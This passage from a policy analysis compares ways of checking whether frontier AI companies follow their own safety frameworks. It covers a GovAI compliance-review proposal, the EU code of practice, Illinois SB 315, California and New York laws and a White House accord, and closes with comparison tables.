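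Different readers can get different versions of a report. A government might receive the full report and publicly vouch for its reliability, much as bank supervisors do. However, employees and managers may be less candid if they expect a regulator to read what they say. Under a voluntary arrangement, governments also have no guarantee of seeing more than the public does. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in December 2026 to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted METR report on AI research. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

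### The promises of Anthropic and G42

Anthropic promises to commission, "on approximately an annual basis", a third-party review of whether it kept its policy's main procedural commitments. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer would presumably check whether Anthropic published a risk report on time and sent it to the board, but not whether the report's conclusions were right. Homewood and colleagues list G42 as having made a similar commitment by May 2025.

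Anthropic's clause does not require it to publish the result, name the reviewer or announce that a review has happened. If Anthropic published nothing, the public could not tell whether it had skipped the review, passed it or failed it. This gap is odd because the same policy asks reviewers of risk reports to make their findings public. Anthropic could easily close it.

### After a bad finding

Anthropic's clause also sets no consequence for failing a review. Homewood and colleagues offer companies three possible responses. A company can carry on as planned, which may make a first review easier to accept but gives managers little reason to fix anything. It can also postpone certain actions, such as training or releasing a model, either until it complies in key areas or until it complies in every area.

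The strictest option could let trivial lapses block important work. Under it, Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 might have held up a model until the company had addressed the lapse. Delaying only for key areas seems more reasonable, provided that, before the review begins, the company names those areas and the actions it will delay. But the paper's proposal would let the company act only on findings it agrees with, so it could easily avoid delaying a launch by disagreeing with a finding. Both kinds of delay also tempt staff to make quick, inadequate fixes.

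Evidence from model evaluations suggests that companies often do not respond publicly to outside findings. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 179 of the findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

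Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the risks, since some may have fixed a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator. The findings also concern models, and a company may find it harder to dismiss proof that it broke its own promise. Still, the study gives little reason to assume that a company will visibly correct a failure when it doesn't have to.

### Three packages

Homewood and colleagues combine their options into three packages, which companies can mix.

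| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Light control framework | Full control framework |
| Disclosure | Announce that the review took place | Publish the overall result; give key outsiders a summary | Publish a summary; give key outsiders detailed results |
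| Response to failures | No delay | Postpone some steps, such as a release, until the company fixes failures in a few key areas | The same, for a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The key outsiders are business customers, industry bodies and relevant parts of government.

Some choices limit the usefulness of others. If the reviewer sees only structural evidence, an evaluation firm has almost nothing technical to examine, and a control framework is of little use. A company that wants a full control framework later should start with a light one, because grading the safety framework as written gives the company no controls to build on.

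The yearly review schedule also limits what a promised delay can achieve. If a review finds that a company skipped a required safeguard on a model already in use, the company can delay only its next model.

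## How the proposal compares with the EU code and US audit rules

Homewood and colleagues left nearly every choice to the company, including whether to have a review. Governments have since narrowed some of those choices. Signatories of the EU code of practice must check themselves every year, Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026.

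### The EU code

The EU AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign the code's Safety and Security chapter commit to write, implement and update a safety framework.

When Homewood and colleagues wrote their proposal, the code was in its third draft, which by their account recommended that companies assess whether they will adhere to their frameworks. The final text of July 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), also requires companies to review their past adherence. They must do an assessment every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think that the framework or their adherence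 to it has materially weakened. To assess adherence, the company records any departures from the framework and the reasons for them, and if more are likely, it plans how to prevent them. To assess adequacy, it judges whether the framework suits the risks of its models now and over the next 12 months.

The code therefore combines the two kinds of check that the GovAI proposal separates, but the measure lets the company do both itself, without an outside assessor. Another measure calls for "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" to the board or a similar body, but this concerns whether the company's risk processes are adequate, not whether staff followed them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, would struggle to use that clause to demand a compliance review. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, which Homewood and colleagues use as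 an example of a law with compliance audits, requires an independent auditor.

The EU code is stricter about testing models. Independent outside evaluators must test a model for systemic risks in addition to the company's own tests, unless the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. Evaluators may not depend on the company financially or be under its control. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests, twice as long as METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. But such tests would not usually reveal that a company had skipped an approval.

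The AI Office receives the complete framework within five business days of the company's final approval. It also receives a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The company may redact the model report only where national security law requires it. The code does not list the yearly adherence assessment among the documents companies must send, but they must keep track of their key risk decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. An active regulator could therefore learn much of what a compliance reviewer would. The public gets only summaries of frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

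If a company judges a model's risks unacceptable, it commits not to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced them. This commitment is firmer than the optional delays in the GovAI proposal, but it relies on the company's own judgement. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start a year later and include requesting information and recalling models (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

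In August 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Five of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks in METR's index were not on the list: Meta, Nvidia, G42, Magic and NAVER. A company that has not signed must still meet any duties it has under the Act, but can choose another way to prove that it does.

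### Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. The bill, SB 315, had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Its audit rule applies to large frontier developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

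Law firms differ on the scope of the Illinois audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, refer to an annual audit of developers' compliance without naming a particular part of the Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the audit as covering only the section on safety frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports DLA Piper's reading, because the auditor examines compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10.

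Section 10 requires a developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the audit is mainly a compliance review. The section also requires developers to report on new models and to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as capability thresholds and the security of model weights, but the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

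The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The Act does not define substantial compliance or material deviation, so the auditor must decide which lapses matter. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 would probably not count as material, but its tests without proper elicitation might.

The Act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. This would allow accountants to work with evaluators, as Homewood and colleagues suggest. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must not make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act does not expressly prohibit the auditor from selling the developer other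 services.

While the bill was before the Senate in May, Republican leader John Curran objected that nothing in the draft would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor (WTTW News, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Legislators then added qualification rules, and Curran became a co-sponsor. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) finds the rules inadequate because auditors need no licence and answer to no disciplinary board. Both Malackowskis co-founded AIQA Global, an AI assurance company that could profit from the profession they want, but they are right that these requirements are missing. They are less convincing when they suggest that the law forbids research ties between evaluation labs and AI companies, because it forbids financial interests, and METR reportedly takes no money from Anthropic.

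The auditor can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. This should cover internal reports, emails and logs. The company may insist that auditors read the materials on its premises and take no notes. The Act does not mention staff interviews or tests that the auditor runs, so a company could resist both.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Even the most comprehensive GovAI package includes only a published summary. The report must also state the auditor's methods and the kinds of information the auditor saw, so readers can judge how far to trust it. However, the company itself can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, though it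 must justify the cuts as far as it safely can. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report.

A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Under the Act, a failed audit is not grounds for delaying a model. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, though a published finding that a company broke its promises could also harm its reputation or help people suing it on other grounds.

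The first audit report may take a while. The Act takes effect in 2027, but the duties to have a framework and hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The rules could also change before then. Miller (2026) reported in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* that technology lobbyists planned to seek amendments.

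### California and New York

Most of the Illinois Act follows two earlier laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to DLA Piper. Neither requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law firm Akerman says that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework.

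The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The most useful evidence came from OpenAI's own system card, so a less candid company would have been harder to challenge.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in policies that do not work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a role in checking it. The report calls this a critical first step and concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Some of its writers, including Sophie Williams of GovAI, also worked on the compliance review proposal, so the two works do not independently support outside checks.

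### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

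The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Under the timetable, reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

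The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors might check. An auditor could start with the company's published safety framework, but the timetable does not require this. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract, since the timetable sets no date for the auditor to finish. The timetable also does not specify what the auditor may see or what the company must publish.

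Federal legislation could be more demanding. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers. This would fill the gap that Malackowski and Malackowski identified in Illinois. Illinois would let developers follow a federal law in place of the state Act, but only if that law required independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

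### Voluntary or mandatory?

The best argument for starting with voluntary reviews is that nobody has much experience checking whether a frontier AI company follows its safety framework. Even the best current audits reach only the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues define. If legislators write a method into law now, they may choose a bad one, and auditors could learn to produce reports that satisfy the law but reveal little. A voluntary review is easier to redesign if the first attempt is poor.

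Staff may also speak more openly when a finding cannot lead directly to a fine. In Illinois, an engineer's admission that a test was skipped could help the attorney general sue.

Another objection is that the threat of fines encourages companies to write vague frameworks, since it is hard to prove that anyone broke a vague promise. This is a real danger, but audits are not its main cause. Companies in California already have this incentive because the state requires them to comply with their frameworks, even though it has no audit rule. An auditor could at least make the vagueness public.

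The case for mandatory audits is that the companies most likely to fail one have the least reason to volunteer. As of May 2025, only Anthropic and G42 had promised a compliance review, and the outside assessors now at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly do work other than compliance reviews. A company that volunteers can also set easy terms for its review, and it bears costs that its competitors avoid.

The case for mandatory audits seems stronger, mainly because voluntary promises have produced so little checking of this kind. Lack of experience is a good reason to prepare, and the delay until 2028 gives companies time to do so. They could turn their frameworks into testable controls and run a trial review in 2027, using the auditors they have promised the White House. This would reveal problems before a published audit and show auditors which records they need.

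Mandatory audits would still leave companies free to promise too little. The EU code handles this better, because signatories must define measurable levels of risk, add a safety margin and justify accepting the remaining risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. If they use the same framework in Europe and Illinois, the Illinois auditor will check promises that meet the EU's requirements, and the AI Office will be able to read the published results. The companies could avoid this by writing a separate, weaker framework for Illinois.

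| | GovAI proposal | EU code | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | Mandatory audits from 2028 | Mandatory frameworks; no audit | Voluntary |
| What the check covers | Compliance with the company's own framework | Adherence to the framework and its adequacy | Compliance with Section 10, including the company's own framework | No required check | Not specified in the timetable |
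| Who checks | Outside reviewer | The company; outsiders test models | Independent auditor chosen by the company | No auditor | External auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Access | From structural evidence to all four tiers | AI Office gets frameworks and model reports, and other records on request | All materials reasonably necessary | No auditor access | Not specified in the timetable |
| What the public gets | From an announcement to a summary | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Audit summary and redacted report within 30 days | Frameworks and model reports | Not specified in the timetable |
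| After a failure | Optional delay | Company's own remediation plan; Commission can enforce the AI Act | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fine of up to $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Not specified in the timetable |
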